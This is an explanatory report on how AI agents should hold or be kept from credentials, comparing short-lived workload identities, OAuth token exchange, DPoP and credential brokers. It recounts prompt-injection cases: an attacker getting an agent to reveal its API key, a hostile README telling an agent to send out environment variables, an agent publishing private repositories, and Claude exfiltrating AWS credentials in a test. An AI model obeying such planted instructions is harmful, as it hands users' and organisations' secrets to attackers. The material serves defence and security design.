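# Credentials for AI agents: whether untrusted code should hold them, and how they can be leased or mediated

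## Issuing a credential and letting code hold it are two decisions

A credential is anything that makes a service accept a request as authorised, such as a password, an API key (a secret string that a program sends with its requests), an access token, a certificate or a signing key. Organisations have long had to decide which people and programs receive credentials, and mature software exists for this. An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it call tools and run code to complete a task. Organisations that use agents must also decide whether the code an agent runs should hold the credential. The model wrote or downloaded much of that code during the task, and no trusted person has checked it. An organisation can therefore be right to issue a credential for the agent's task but wrong to put it where the agent's code can read it.

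METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a theft that shows why this difference matters. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a personal virtual machine rented from Amazon. The machine contained an API key for METR's account with a model provider. The researcher controlled the agents through a web dashboard, which they had deliberately put on the internet behind a Google login. The dashboard was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI had written it with little human review, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login, leaving the dashboard open to anyone for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found the site by searching lists of newly registered websites for words connected with AI agents. The attacker prompted an agent to reveal its key, added their own login key so they could return, and spent three weeks using up model credits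 worth about $600,000. Nobody noticed, partly because the provider had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill, and partly because METR had no way to cap spending on that kind of key.

Judging by METR's account, issuing the key to the researcher was quite a good decision. The key gave access only to publicly available models, the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive, and METR believes that the attacker reached no sensitive information. The problem was where the key ended up. METR's later changes address this with clearer rules about putting its credentials on machines it does not own, and a security review before researchers deploy applications publicly. The dashboard's login was broken, and a working one would have kept this attacker out, but a login controls only who can type into the dashboard. An agent also reads web pages, documents and other people's code,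 any of which could contain an attacker's instructions.

Criminals will buy a key like this. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool whose buyers enter stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, a budget and a list of targets. The keys' owners are charged for the usage. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google's threat researchers found more than 23,800 stolen secrets on one criminal server, and that thieves have begun searching the configuration files of AI development tools.

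### Three controls that check who is asking

"The agent has a key" is imprecise because an agent has several parts. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrids of AI models and traditional software, typically with a memory, a set of tools and an external environment on which the tools act. The model only produces text. An ordinary program called the harness gives the model input, finds the tool calls in its output and carries them out. A tool may read a file, send a web request or run a command. Careful operators have the harness run commands inside a sandbox, which is a container or virtual machine with restricted access to files and the network.

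The key may therefore sit with the harness, which somebody wrote and presumably reviewed, or in the sandbox, where a command the model generated can read it. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, similarly treats the model-driven process and everything it starts as untrusted, but not the runtime that launches them and owns their network connections.

The standard controls do not separate issuing a credential from letting code hold it. A secrets manager stores or generates credentials and gives them to callers that have proved their identity and satisfy a policy. A running program can prove its identity with a workload identity, which the platform issues based on evidence about where and how the program runs. Identity and access management (IAM) is the set of rules for which identity may do what to which resource. The three work closely together. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how HashiCorp's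 Vault, a widely used secrets manager, now lets an agent exchange a workload identity directly for a Vault token and use it to fetch secrets.

All three depend on who is making the request. IAM rules also cover the action and the resource, but each rule attaches to an identity and applies equally to every request made under it. SPIRE, a system that issues workload identities, first checks such things as the process's user ID, service account and container image fingerprint, so that a rogue process cannot get another workload's identity. But if the agent installs a package whose install script runs in the agent's container under the agent's user ID, those checks give the same results for the script as for the agent, so the script qualifies for the agent's identity. The model also has that identity when it acts on text written by a stranger.

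*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the perspective of the service that receives the request. Workload identity authenticates the runtime but doesn't identify the user and task it is acting for, which the service also needs. A static API key provides even less information, because the service can't use it to distinguish the intended agent from a compromised runtime.

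The distinction is older than agents. The glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a "principal" (the entity that answers for what happens) access to information. A separate entry defines confinement as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. This problem arises in an agent's sandbox, which is full of borrowed programs. Research on coding agents has been slow to address even how credentials are issued. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work on access control as assuming that agents already have a way to get limited, revocable credentials, and has two papers in its category on how they get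 them.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection makes a correctly identified agent do the wrong thing. It occurs when the agent reads material containing instructions and the model follows them as if its user had written them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that asks for approval, and the model approves. Kim and colleagues call this indirect injection because the attacker plants text where the agent will find it, without interacting with the agent. The METR attacker had an easier task because they could type to the agent directly.

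The name recalls SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent protection, because they have no separate channel for instructions. A model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to give the user's words priority, or they can mark outside text as data. Both make attacks harder, but neither enforces a boundary between instructions and data. He advises assuming that some injections will succeed, and judging a system by what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools.

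Hostile code can take an agent's credentials without prompt injection. In a note on an attack against a coding agent, Willison (2026) accepts a reader's correction that the model had not followed malicious instructions from the website and that the failure was in the environment around it. A model that resisted every injected instruction would still run install scripts and test suites it had not read closely. Willison endorses the advice to keep login keys and cloud credentials out of the agent's runtime, which addresses both prompt injection and hostile code.

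### Degrees of holding

Code holds a credential if it can read or copy the credential, or get a reusable equivalent. The access code has can be closer to or further from holding it.

The nearest position is the model's context, the text the model is working from. A credential gets there when somebody pastes it into a prompt or a tool prints it. Anyone who can then get the model to repeat its context can get the credential. *Agyn* (2026), which describes an open-source platform for running agents, calls passing credentials through the context unsafe because of indirect injection. The platform puts a secret only in the container that needs it, usually one that runs a tool, and never in the container that drives the model.

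Far more often the credential sits in a file or an environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to a program and to any programs it starts). It is not in the model's context, but one command would display it. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, in configuration files that every user of the machine could read, and in settings files in the agents' workspaces. Ganesan recounts a 2025 attack that exploited this way of storing credentials. Malicious versions of Nx, a software package, used AI command-line tools already installed on developers' machines to look for credentials, and collected 2,349 of them from 1,079 machines.

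Code can effectively hold a credential even when no copy is stored on the machine. Many cloud machines have a metadata address, reachable only from inside the machine, that returns a temporary credential to any program that requests one, and a local socket can do the same. A search of the disk would find no secrets, but the agent's code could still obtain a token and send it anywhere. Platforms may also supply credentials that nobody asked for. Kubernetes, which runs containers across groups of machines, places an access token in each container unless the operator turns that off. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends turning it off, particularly for sandboxes that execute code.

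In the last position, the code can use the credential only through another program. *Caging the Agents* describes a design in which the agent sends its request to a neighbouring process, called a broker from here on. The broker adds the key, forwards the request and returns the reply. An SSH agent, which is an ordinary utility with no AI in it, does something similar for login keys by signing a challenge without releasing the key. An SSH agent also works through a socket, so the presence of a socket doesn't show whether the code holds the credential. That depends on whether the reply contains a reusable credential or only the result of one request. Code that gets only results does not hold the credential, but it can still cause requests, including harmful ones.

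### Theft, misuse and the confused deputy

An attacker can steal a credential by copying it for use elsewhere, or misuse it by getting its legitimate holder, or a broker, to do something harmful with it. METR suffered a theft. Ganesan's list of incidents includes a clear case of misuse from 2025, in which an attacker filed a malicious issue (a public bug report) in a GitHub repository. An agent read the issue, then read its user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project). The attacker didn't need to copy the token because the agent used it for them, and it covered every repository the user could reach.

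Theft and misuse of a credential call for different defences. A thief can take their time, work from any machine, and try everything the credential permits. An attacker who relies on misuse has to work through the agent while it runs, but the requests then come from the expected machine under the expected identity, so the service's logs may show little that looks odd.

The oldest advice against both is to limit what the credential gives access to. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced for a university security course in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse of a privilege. The principle lists programs and users separately, so a user's entitlement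 to a privilege does not by itself entitle each program the user runs. Extending the privilege to a program is a separate decision, which METR's researcher made, perhaps without noticing.

The principle is hard to apply to agents because "the job" keeps changing. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, points out that an agent may need to read a database for one operation and write to a deployment system for the next. Fixed rules then have to cover everything it might need. Even if each credential grants little access, together they grant more than any single service account would have had.

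Least privilege also cannot prevent harm done with a privilege that the job requires. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in the system directory where the compiler was kept, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output from the compiler. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

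Hardy finds that the obvious repairs fail. The compiler cannot refuse to write outside the user's own directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. If it refused the billing file by name, somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. He concludes that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user who invoked it and the company that installed it, and has no way to specify which authority a given write should use. He favours using a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give it one for the billing file without having the right to use that file.

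The remedy works because the compiler's programmer knows on whose behalf each line of code writes a file. A language model has no such line, because it receives the user's request and the stranger's text together, and both may influence what it does next. For this reason David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that they can be fixed the way an ordinary confused deputy can. He passes on a rule of thumb, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. The rule is attractive but severe, since an agent that has read one page by a stranger would have to finish its work with a stranger's permissions.

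### A coding agent with three credentials

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a software package. The agent must find the bug, change the code, test the change against a staging API (a trial copy of a live service) and open a pull request for a colleague to review. The package relies on a dependency, software written by someone else, and the agent reads its README to learn how to call it. The README contains a hostile instruction. The job involves three credentials.

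| Credential | Why the job needs it | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model-provider key | The harness sends it with every call to the model | Run any model the account can reach, from any machine, at the owner's expense |
| Staging API token | The tests send requests to the trial service | Read, change or delete whatever the test account can reach there |
| Code-host token | The agent pushes a branch and opens the pull request | Read other repositories or alter other branches, as far as its scope extends |

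A fourth credential, the token for publishing the package to its public registry, should be absent because the job doesn't need it. Developers' machines often have one anyway. Ganesan's list includes Shai-Hulud, a worm that stole such tokens and used them to publish itself inside its victims' packages.

All three credentials start out as bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, and are in environment variables inside the sandbox. This is similar to the usual arrangement Ganesan describes, in which agents inherit whatever the developer's environment contains. The hostile instruction can take two forms. In one, a note for "automated tools" contains a request to send a list of all environment variables to a diagnostics address before running the tests. If the model complies, all three credentials are stolen at once. In the other, the note describes an extra line for the package's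 release script as a known fix, and the agent includes the line in its pull request. This is misuse rather than theft, since nothing leaks and the code-host token does only what the developer issued it to do.

The example is made up, but published sources describe similar risks. Ganesan counts README files among the untrusted material that agents read while working. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file for an AI code editor, packaged as part of a "coding challenge", that security scanners failed to flag for several days. *Lingering Authority* (2026) tests coding agents on related scenarios, including tampered dependencies and unauthorised version-control actions, though in local repositories with stand-ins for the real services.

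By the time the model reads the README, the secrets manager has already released the tokens to the correct workload, and the IAM rules permit each service to accept them. The job doesn't need the staging token until the tests begin, or the code-host token until it has a fix to submit, but any command the agent runs in the meantime can read both.

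## The case for giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

The developer in the example let the agent use three tokens that were already on the machine. Many identity specialists would still let the agent hold tokens, but of a different kind. They see an agent as a workload, meaning a running program, and organisations have spent years learning how to give running programs access. These specialists would give each agent its own identity, which it would exchange for credentials that each work at one service and expire within minutes or hours.

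Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo set out much of this case in *Back to the Future*, a post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They see organisations repeating old mistakes with agents. People share their own passwords with agents, leave API keys in configuration files and logs, or run an agent under their own user account, which lets it do everything they can. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates it. They point out that the standards needed to start on this already exist.

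When an agent uses the developer's account, every log records its actions under the developer's name. Giving the agent its own identity lets investigators trace what it did and lets an administrator shut it off without locking the developer out. Short-lived credentials also work with existing software, because Git, cloud command-line tools and test suites read credentials from files or environment variables, where a token that lasts an hour works as well as one that lasts a year.

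Short-lived credentials also limit how long a stolen key works. The thief who stole a key from METR used it for three weeks. If the key had expired every hour, the thief would have had to return to the machine for each new one. That might not have stopped this thief, who had left a way back in, but it would have given METR more chances to notice. A stolen credential can still do harm before it expires, so the argument for short-lived ones is that the loss will be small enough to accept, which depends partly on how fast thieves use what they steal.

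### Getting an identity without a first secret

A program that fetches credentials from a secrets manager must first prove what it is. If it does so with a password, the organisation has to store that password where the program can read it, and so still has a secret to protect. SPIFFE, a standard for naming programs and proving their identity, and SPIRE, its reference software, instead get the proof from the platform the program runs on. Segat (2026) calls this "secretless" in *Federating Trust Perimeters*.

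1. SPIRE runs a helper on every machine. (Its developers call the helper an agent, though there is no AI in it.) The helper proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a document from the cloud provider or with a security chip. This is node attestation.
2. An operator tells the server which programs should have which identities. An entry might give the name spiffe://example.com/coding-agent to any process that runs from a particular container image under a particular service account.
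3. A program asks for its identity through a local socket, without presenting a password. The helper learns from the operating system which process is calling, asks Kubernetes or the container runtime about it, and compares the answers with the operator's entries. This is workload attestation.
4. If they match, the program receives an identity document called an SVID, usually a certificate with its private key. SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default, and the helper replaces each one before it expires.

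The operator never has to store a secret for the program, but may need one for the machine it runs on if no cloud provider or security chip can confirm the machine's identity. Segat includes secrets supplied at deployment among the ways a machine can identify itself.

Segat also notes that the socket is unauthenticated by design, so the only protection is the check on which process is calling. A process that passes the check gets both the certificate and its private key. It can copy them and use them elsewhere until the certificate expires, so it holds the identity just as it might hold an API key.

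*AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes a rival identity protocol for agents, objects that SPIRE needs dedicated servers and issues certificates too slowly for agents that exist only briefly. The objection about servers is fair, especially for a developer with one laptop, but the one about speed is harder to reconcile with Segat's account. Segat writes that SPIRE is meant to serve short-lived programs that a platform starts and stops automatically, and that one engineer can manage thousands of certificates with a few configuration objects.

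SPIFFE solves only authentication, as Segat says. Something else has to turn the identity into access.

### Vault leases and cloud role sessions

Vault, HashiCorp's secrets manager, can create database logins on demand, which HashiCorp calls dynamic secrets. When a program proves its identity and the policy allows its request, Vault uses its administrator account on the database to create a new user with a random password and permissions that an operator has set in a template. It returns the username and password with a lease, which has an ID, a duration and a flag showing whether the program may renew it.

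A program that needs more time must request a renewal before the lease runs out. Vault counts the extension from the moment of the request, up to a maximum set by the operator. When the lease ends, or when an operator revokes it early, Vault deletes the database user, so any stolen copy of the password stops working too. An operator can also revoke the token that the program used to talk to Vault, which revokes every lease the program obtained with it.

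All of this works only if Vault can create and delete accounts at the service. Vault also has a plain key-value store for secrets created elsewhere, such as an API key from a provider's website. Vault can stop handing out that key, but existing copies keep working until someone cancels the key with the provider.

Cloud providers have their own version. In Amazon's cloud, AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a program takes on for a limited time. The program asks AWS for a role session and receives a temporary key that carries the role's permissions. The caller may attach a session policy, and the session then has only the permissions that appear in both:

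session permissions = role permissions ∩ session policy

Suppose the role can read and write forty storage buckets but not delete them, and the session policy allows reading one bucket and deleting another. The session can then only read the first bucket, unless a rule attached to a bucket names the session and grants it more. The caller writes the session policy, so an agent that requests its own session can leave the policy out and get all of the role's permissions. To prevent this, a trusted launcher has to request the session and pass the agent only the resulting key.

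An AWS role session lasts an hour by default, but the caller can request as little as fifteen minutes, and an administrator can allow up to twelve hours. Even fifteen minutes is longer than many of an agent's steps, which is one reason some designers prefer to end access when the subtask ends. AWS has no command that cancels a temporary key, but it checks permissions on every request, so administrators usually end a session early by adding a rule to the role that refuses every session issued before a given time. This also cuts off any other program using the role until it requests a new session. A compromised program that can still request sessions can get a new one too. If each agent has its own role, an administrator can cut off one agent without interrupting the others, and can stop it from starting a new session by also removing its permission to take on the role.

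OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations. Incident responders have to do both, because ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

### Recording who acts for whom

A workload identity leaves out the user the agent is acting for. OAuth, the common framework for letting one program use another service on a user's behalf, can supply it through a standard called token exchange (RFC 8693). The program sends an authorisation server a token that represents the user, and optionally a second one that represents the agent. It names the service it wants to call and the permissions it needs. If policy allows, the server returns a new token for that service. The claims inside, which are the token's statements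 about itself, might read:

```
{
  "sub": "developer@example.com",
  "aud": "https://staging.example.com",
  "scope": "run-tests",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/coding-agent" }
}
```

The "sub" claim identifies the user, and the "act" claim identifies the agent acting for them. If the coding agent hands the work to a testing agent, which makes its own token exchange, the server can put the testing agent in the outer "act" claim and nest the coding agent inside it. A service must base its access decision on the outermost actor and treat the nested actors only as a record of who acted earlier.

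Identifying both the user and the agent helps with access control as well as logging. *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, which describes how to secure agents on Kubernetes, has a tool server allow an action only if both the user and the agent are permitted to take it. This prevents a junior employee from using a powerful agent to reach data the employee isn't allowed to access.

Prakash criticises token exchange for leaving no record of the original chain of authorisation, while *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) credits it with recording that chain. The standard partly supports both. It defines an "act" claim, which can be nested to record successive actors, but a server may omit the claim and issue a token that looks as if the user were acting alone. An organisation that wants attribution has to configure its server to include the claim. Prakash's other complaint,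 that only the server can narrow an OAuth token, is better supported. An agent that wants to give a helper half of its permissions has to request a narrower token from the server.

OpenAI recommends the same general arrangement. A user's request creates a task token tied to the user and to the agent's runtime. The agent's harness exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each valid for a particular resource and action.

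### Tying a token to a key

All the tokens so far could be bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449) makes an OAuth token sender-constrained, so that it works only with a private key. The program generates a key pair, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the program sends the token and a proof, which is a small signed statement containing the request's method (such as GET or POST), the address without its query string, the time, a unique ID and a hash of the token. The service checks that the key behind the signature matches the fingerprint. Somebody who finds only the token in a log cannot use it, and NIST expects DPoP to mitigate many kinds of token theft.

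The proof doesn't cover most of the request, including the body, the query string and nearly all the headers. When the coding agent opens a pull request, the proof shows that the holder of the key sent a POST to the right address, but it doesn't verify the code in the pull request.

A more serious gap for agents is that DPoP loses its guarantee once an attacker can run code inside the client, as Daniel Fett and his co-authors acknowledge in the 2023 standard. If the key is in a file, the attacker's code can copy it along with the token. If the key is in hardware that prevents copying, the code can still request signatures, and can even collect proofs for use from another machine. The standard's main examples are malicious scripts in web applications, where such code runs only by accident, whereas a coding agent's sandbox exists to run code that nobody has checked.

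### The rule against passing tokens through

Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent, such as searching a company's tickets, and it often has to call another service to do so. MCP forbids the server from forwarding the agent's token to that service, though this would be the easiest design. A server may accept only tokens issued for itself, and must get a separate token for the service it calls. Without this rule, a carelessly written or malicious server could reuse the agent's token elsewhere, and the service receiving it could not distinguish the server's requests from the agent's. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, the July 2026 revision requires each token to name the server it is for, so that a token for one server fails at another.

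The rule covers less than it may appear to. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current specification, makes authorisation optional and applies it only to servers that an agent reaches over HTTP. Many of a coding agent's tools run on the same machine and communicate with it through standard input and output. For these, the previous revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) directs developers to take credentials from the environment, where an agent following the hostile README could again find the tokens.

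The Agentic AI Foundation explains that an agent may need more permissions as it learns more during a long task, and that under the July revision a client asking for them should keep the ones it requested before. This prevents the task from failing halfway, but it also means that the agent's access tends to grow as it reads more text from strangers.

Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which Zhou and colleagues found that more than 40% offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. Standards are available, as defenders of this position say, but an organisation cannot assume that the tools its agents connect to follow them.

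### Where the official guidance stands

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) set out to show how existing workload-identity and OAuth standards can serve agents without new protocols. They submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Prakash reports that the authorisation section of an early version read "TODO Security". OpenAI's guide still listed the draft as an individual proposal in August, but by 9 September 2026 the IETF's workload-identity working group had adopted it and replaced it with the group's own draft. The group has agreed to work on the subject but has not yet agreed on a standard.

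NIST is at an earlier stage, and its project on agent identity has produced no guideline that an organisation could follow. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper published in February for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk this November. The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), and invites more. It has yet to decide whether to build a demonstration, and a draft project description is still to come.

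OpenAI's guide is finished, but its advice is not binding. It recommends that companies give agents short-lived credentials for each task instead of long-lived or shared ones. It also recommends keeping credentials outside the agent's context window. Storing them in an environment variable would satisfy that recommendation.

### What attestation leaves out

Attestation is informative for conventional software because somebody reviewed the code, and the code determines what the program does. An agent's behaviour also depends on the model, the prompt and everything the agent reads during the task. Its harness can match the reviewed version exactly while the model follows instructions in a stranger's README. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* contrasts agents with a Kubernetes controller, whose fixed code people can review.

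Even the check on the program can miss a malicious script. SPIRE can compare a fingerprint of the file that is executing, but when an agent writes and runs a Python script, that file is the Python interpreter, so the fingerprint is the same whether the script is harmless or malicious.

OpenAI's guide tries to deal with this by widening the idea of identity. It combines the runtime's identity with a list of the agent's software components, the task and often the client and session. A service can then refuse requests that fall outside the task. As OpenAI puts it, "A runtime credential is not task authority." The guide's example is an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing would commit the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI's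 remedy is to require a separate approval for new commitments. This seems right, but the protection comes from the approval and would be the same whether the agent's token lasted an hour or a year.

The Kubernetes framework takes the argument further by advising that service tokens be kept out of code-execution sandboxes, which leaves some of the agent's own code without an identity. It gives every agent and every class of tool server a separate service account, with short-lived tokens that each work for one audience. Even the agent's main container has no network route to the Kubernetes control interface, so it must send requests through a gateway to tool servers that hold the necessary credentials.

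Separate identities are still useful in this design because rules can target them. One sample rule makes Kubernetes refuse any request from an agent's identity to delete a running application or scale it to zero. Kubernetes enforces the rule itself, so it applies even if a thief bypasses the gateway and presents a stolen agent token directly. One independent researcher developed the framework and reports no measurements of attacks or costs, so its value lies in its reasoning.

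### Eight requirements for an agent nobody trusts

Dantuluri and Sundi require identity and authorisation to stop an agent from exceeding the authority explicitly delegated to it, even if an attacker controls everything the model produces. They consider a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that acquires extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent (one to which another agent has delegated part of the job). From these they derive eight requirements and judge how far nine existing standards meet each one.

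| Requirement | Standards they judge to meet it in full |
|---|---|
| A record tracing authority back to a person | Token exchange, Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Authority that can only narrow when delegated | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Tokens tied to one workload | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Short lifetimes | OpenID Connect, OAuth, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Automatic replacement of keys | SPIFFE |
| Prompt revocation that reaches every checkpoint | None |
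| A complete, tamper-evident log | None |
| Decisions made outside the model | OAuth, Macaroons, Biscuit |

Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats that let a holder add restrictions but never remove them. Mutual TLS ties a token to a certificate, and OpenID Connect adds user login to OAuth. The table supports the claim that much of the machinery exists, but little of it deals with cutting off access. Five of the nine standards fully provide short lifetimes, but none fully provides prompt revocation. The ratings are Dantuluri and Sundi's own reading of the specifications and are open to dispute. Their two tables are inconsistent, for instance, on whether MCP partly covers key replacement, revocation and logging.

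They also examined what developers get by default from MCP and from LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents. The three toolkits met none of the eight requirements, and MCP met some in part. They ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP. They acknowledge that none of the toolkits is presented as an authorisation system.

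To show that the pieces fit together, they built a checkpoint in about 160 lines of Python. They call it a broker, but it isn't one in this report's sense, because its agents hold tokens. Each time an agent delegates work, the checkpoint issues a new short-lived token, limited to the subtask and tied to the receiving agent's SVID. It checks that token on every tool call. The checkpoint blocked all four of their attacks, which all succeeded against a typical set-up with one broad bearer token. It also resisted eleven attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop.

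In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent with the broad token could take all 8,100 actions in the environment, while one with a narrow token could take 1.5 on average. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the simulation gave each narrow token exactly the permissions its subtask needed, which nearly guaranteed the result. Dantuluri and Sundi put more weight on the fact that the number of actions a narrow token allows stays the same as the environment grows. That is a real advantage, but it requires somebody to know in advance what a subtask needs, and often nobody does when an agent is looking for a bug.

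Their claim to block the confused deputy should also be read narrowly. The checkpoint can stop an agent from exceeding its delegated permissions but, like least privilege in general, it cannot prevent harm done with a permission the subtask requires.

One attack in the paper's tests succeeded, as expected, because a stolen token works if the thief can also present the victim's SVID. The paper treats this case as covered by the design's assumption that attestation is sound. But in an agent's sandbox, the attack can work even when attestation is sound, because an install script that runs as the agent qualifies for the SVID and its private key.

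Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles. They have not released the code and have not yet tested it with a live model.

### The coding agent with short-lived credentials

Suppose the developer's organisation adopts all this for the agent that is fixing the bug. The harness and the sandbox run in separate containers, and SPIRE gives each its own identity. A trusted launcher decides what the sandbox's identity can obtain. The model provider in this example issues only long-lived keys, so its key stays the same but moves to the harness's container.

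| Credential | New form | What a copy of the sandbox's environment variables gives a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Model-provider key | Unchanged, but only the harness can read it | Nothing |
| Staging API token | Lasts fifteen minutes and works only at the trial service | Up to fifteen minutes with the test account |
| Code-host token | Lasts an hour, covers one repository and cannot merge changes | Up to an hour to read that repository and push branches |

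If an agent with its own short-lived credentials follows a hostile README and lists its environment variables, the leak does much less harm. The thief can't run up a bill with the model provider, read the developer's other repositories or use the same tokens next week. If the organisation also uses DPoP and the services support it, the thief can't use the tokens without the matching private key.

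A better-informed attacker would write a README that tells the agent to run a "diagnostic" program. The program could collect the tokens, request the sandbox's certificate and private key through SPIRE's socket, copy any DPoP key stored in a file, and send everything out. The attacker could then use the certificate from another machine to obtain new tokens for up to an hour. While the program kept running in the sandbox, it could send out each new certificate SPIRE issued. The organisation could prevent this by giving the sandbox no identity, as the Kubernetes framework advises, but then the tests could not authenticate to the staging API.

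The other hostile README, which persuades the agent to add a line to the release script, still works because the new code-host token lets the agent open a pull request. OpenAI's guide describes a similar case, in which a repository contains instructions for a coding agent to install an unapproved dependency and switch off a security test. The guide's safeguards are repository rules that block unsafe changes, the agent's lack of permission to merge, and limits on outgoing network traffic. In the README example, a colleague still has to review the pull request but may not notice the extra line.

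If the colleague misses the line, the agent's own identity helps with the investigation later. The code host's log records that this agent opened the pull request on behalf of this developer. The log can't show that a stranger's README suggested the line, but an investigator can use it to find and check every other change the agent proposed.

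## The case for a broker that keeps credentials away from the agent

The tokens in the coding agent's sandbox are worth stealing even if they expire within the hour. Other designers would keep credentials out of the sandbox and give them to a broker, which makes the authenticated requests and returns only the results.

Proponents of a broker argue that an agent cannot reveal credentials it never held. Anthropic's engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* states that "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated". This holds whether the attempt comes from a careless user, a misbehaving model or an outside attacker, however persuasive the attacker's text is.

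In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into running a ready-made prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine set-up work but included an instruction to read the machine's AWS credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeat runs. The defences inside the model check for actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only controls on the environment would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

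Anthropic had already met this problem in its own hosted service. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the first version kept the harness, the credentials and the code Claude generated in one container. An attacker only had to use an injected instruction to get Claude to read its own environment, and could then use the stolen tokens to start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic considered narrower tokens, as identity specialists would suggest, but objected that they are safe only if their designer correctly guesses what Claude can't do with them, and that such guesses get riskier as models improve. It instead moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens where the sandbox could not reach them.

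### One request through a broker

Suppose the coding agent runs a test that creates an order on the staging API. The test reads its token from an environment variable, as it always has, but the variable now contains a placeholder. The request leaves the test looking like this:

```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: staging.example.com
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-7f3a
```

1. The broker receives the request. On some platforms the network diverts all outgoing traffic to the broker, and on others the agent's software addresses it directly.
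2. The broker identifies the caller. It may know which sandbox the connection came from, ask the operating system which process is at the other end of a local socket, or require a session token or a SPIRE certificate.
3. It checks the destination and the policy. This placeholder stands for a token that may go only to the staging host, and the policy may also limit the method, the path or the contents.
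4. It replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request on over a new encrypted connection.
5. It removes any credentials from the reply and passes the rest to the test.

Some brokers use a named connector instead of a placeholder. The agent asks for "the GitHub connector", and the broker looks up both the address and the credential.

The protection depends heavily on the broker checking where each request is going. Hostile code can send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and a broker that swapped in the real token on every request would give the attacker the token. Anthropic's API has an "unrestricted" setting that inserts a secret on requests to any host the sandbox may contact, which includes the attacker's server if the sandbox may contact the whole internet.

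Replies can leak credentials too. Some services repeat the headers they receive, which would return the real token to the sandbox. If the agent calls an address that creates access tokens, the reply can also contain a new credential. A filter that searches only for the original token would miss the new one, so blocking such addresses in the third step is safer.

The broker's check on the caller usually can't distinguish the agent from an install script running beside it. The script can therefore send requests through the broker, but it can't steal the token.

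### ssh-agent and factotum

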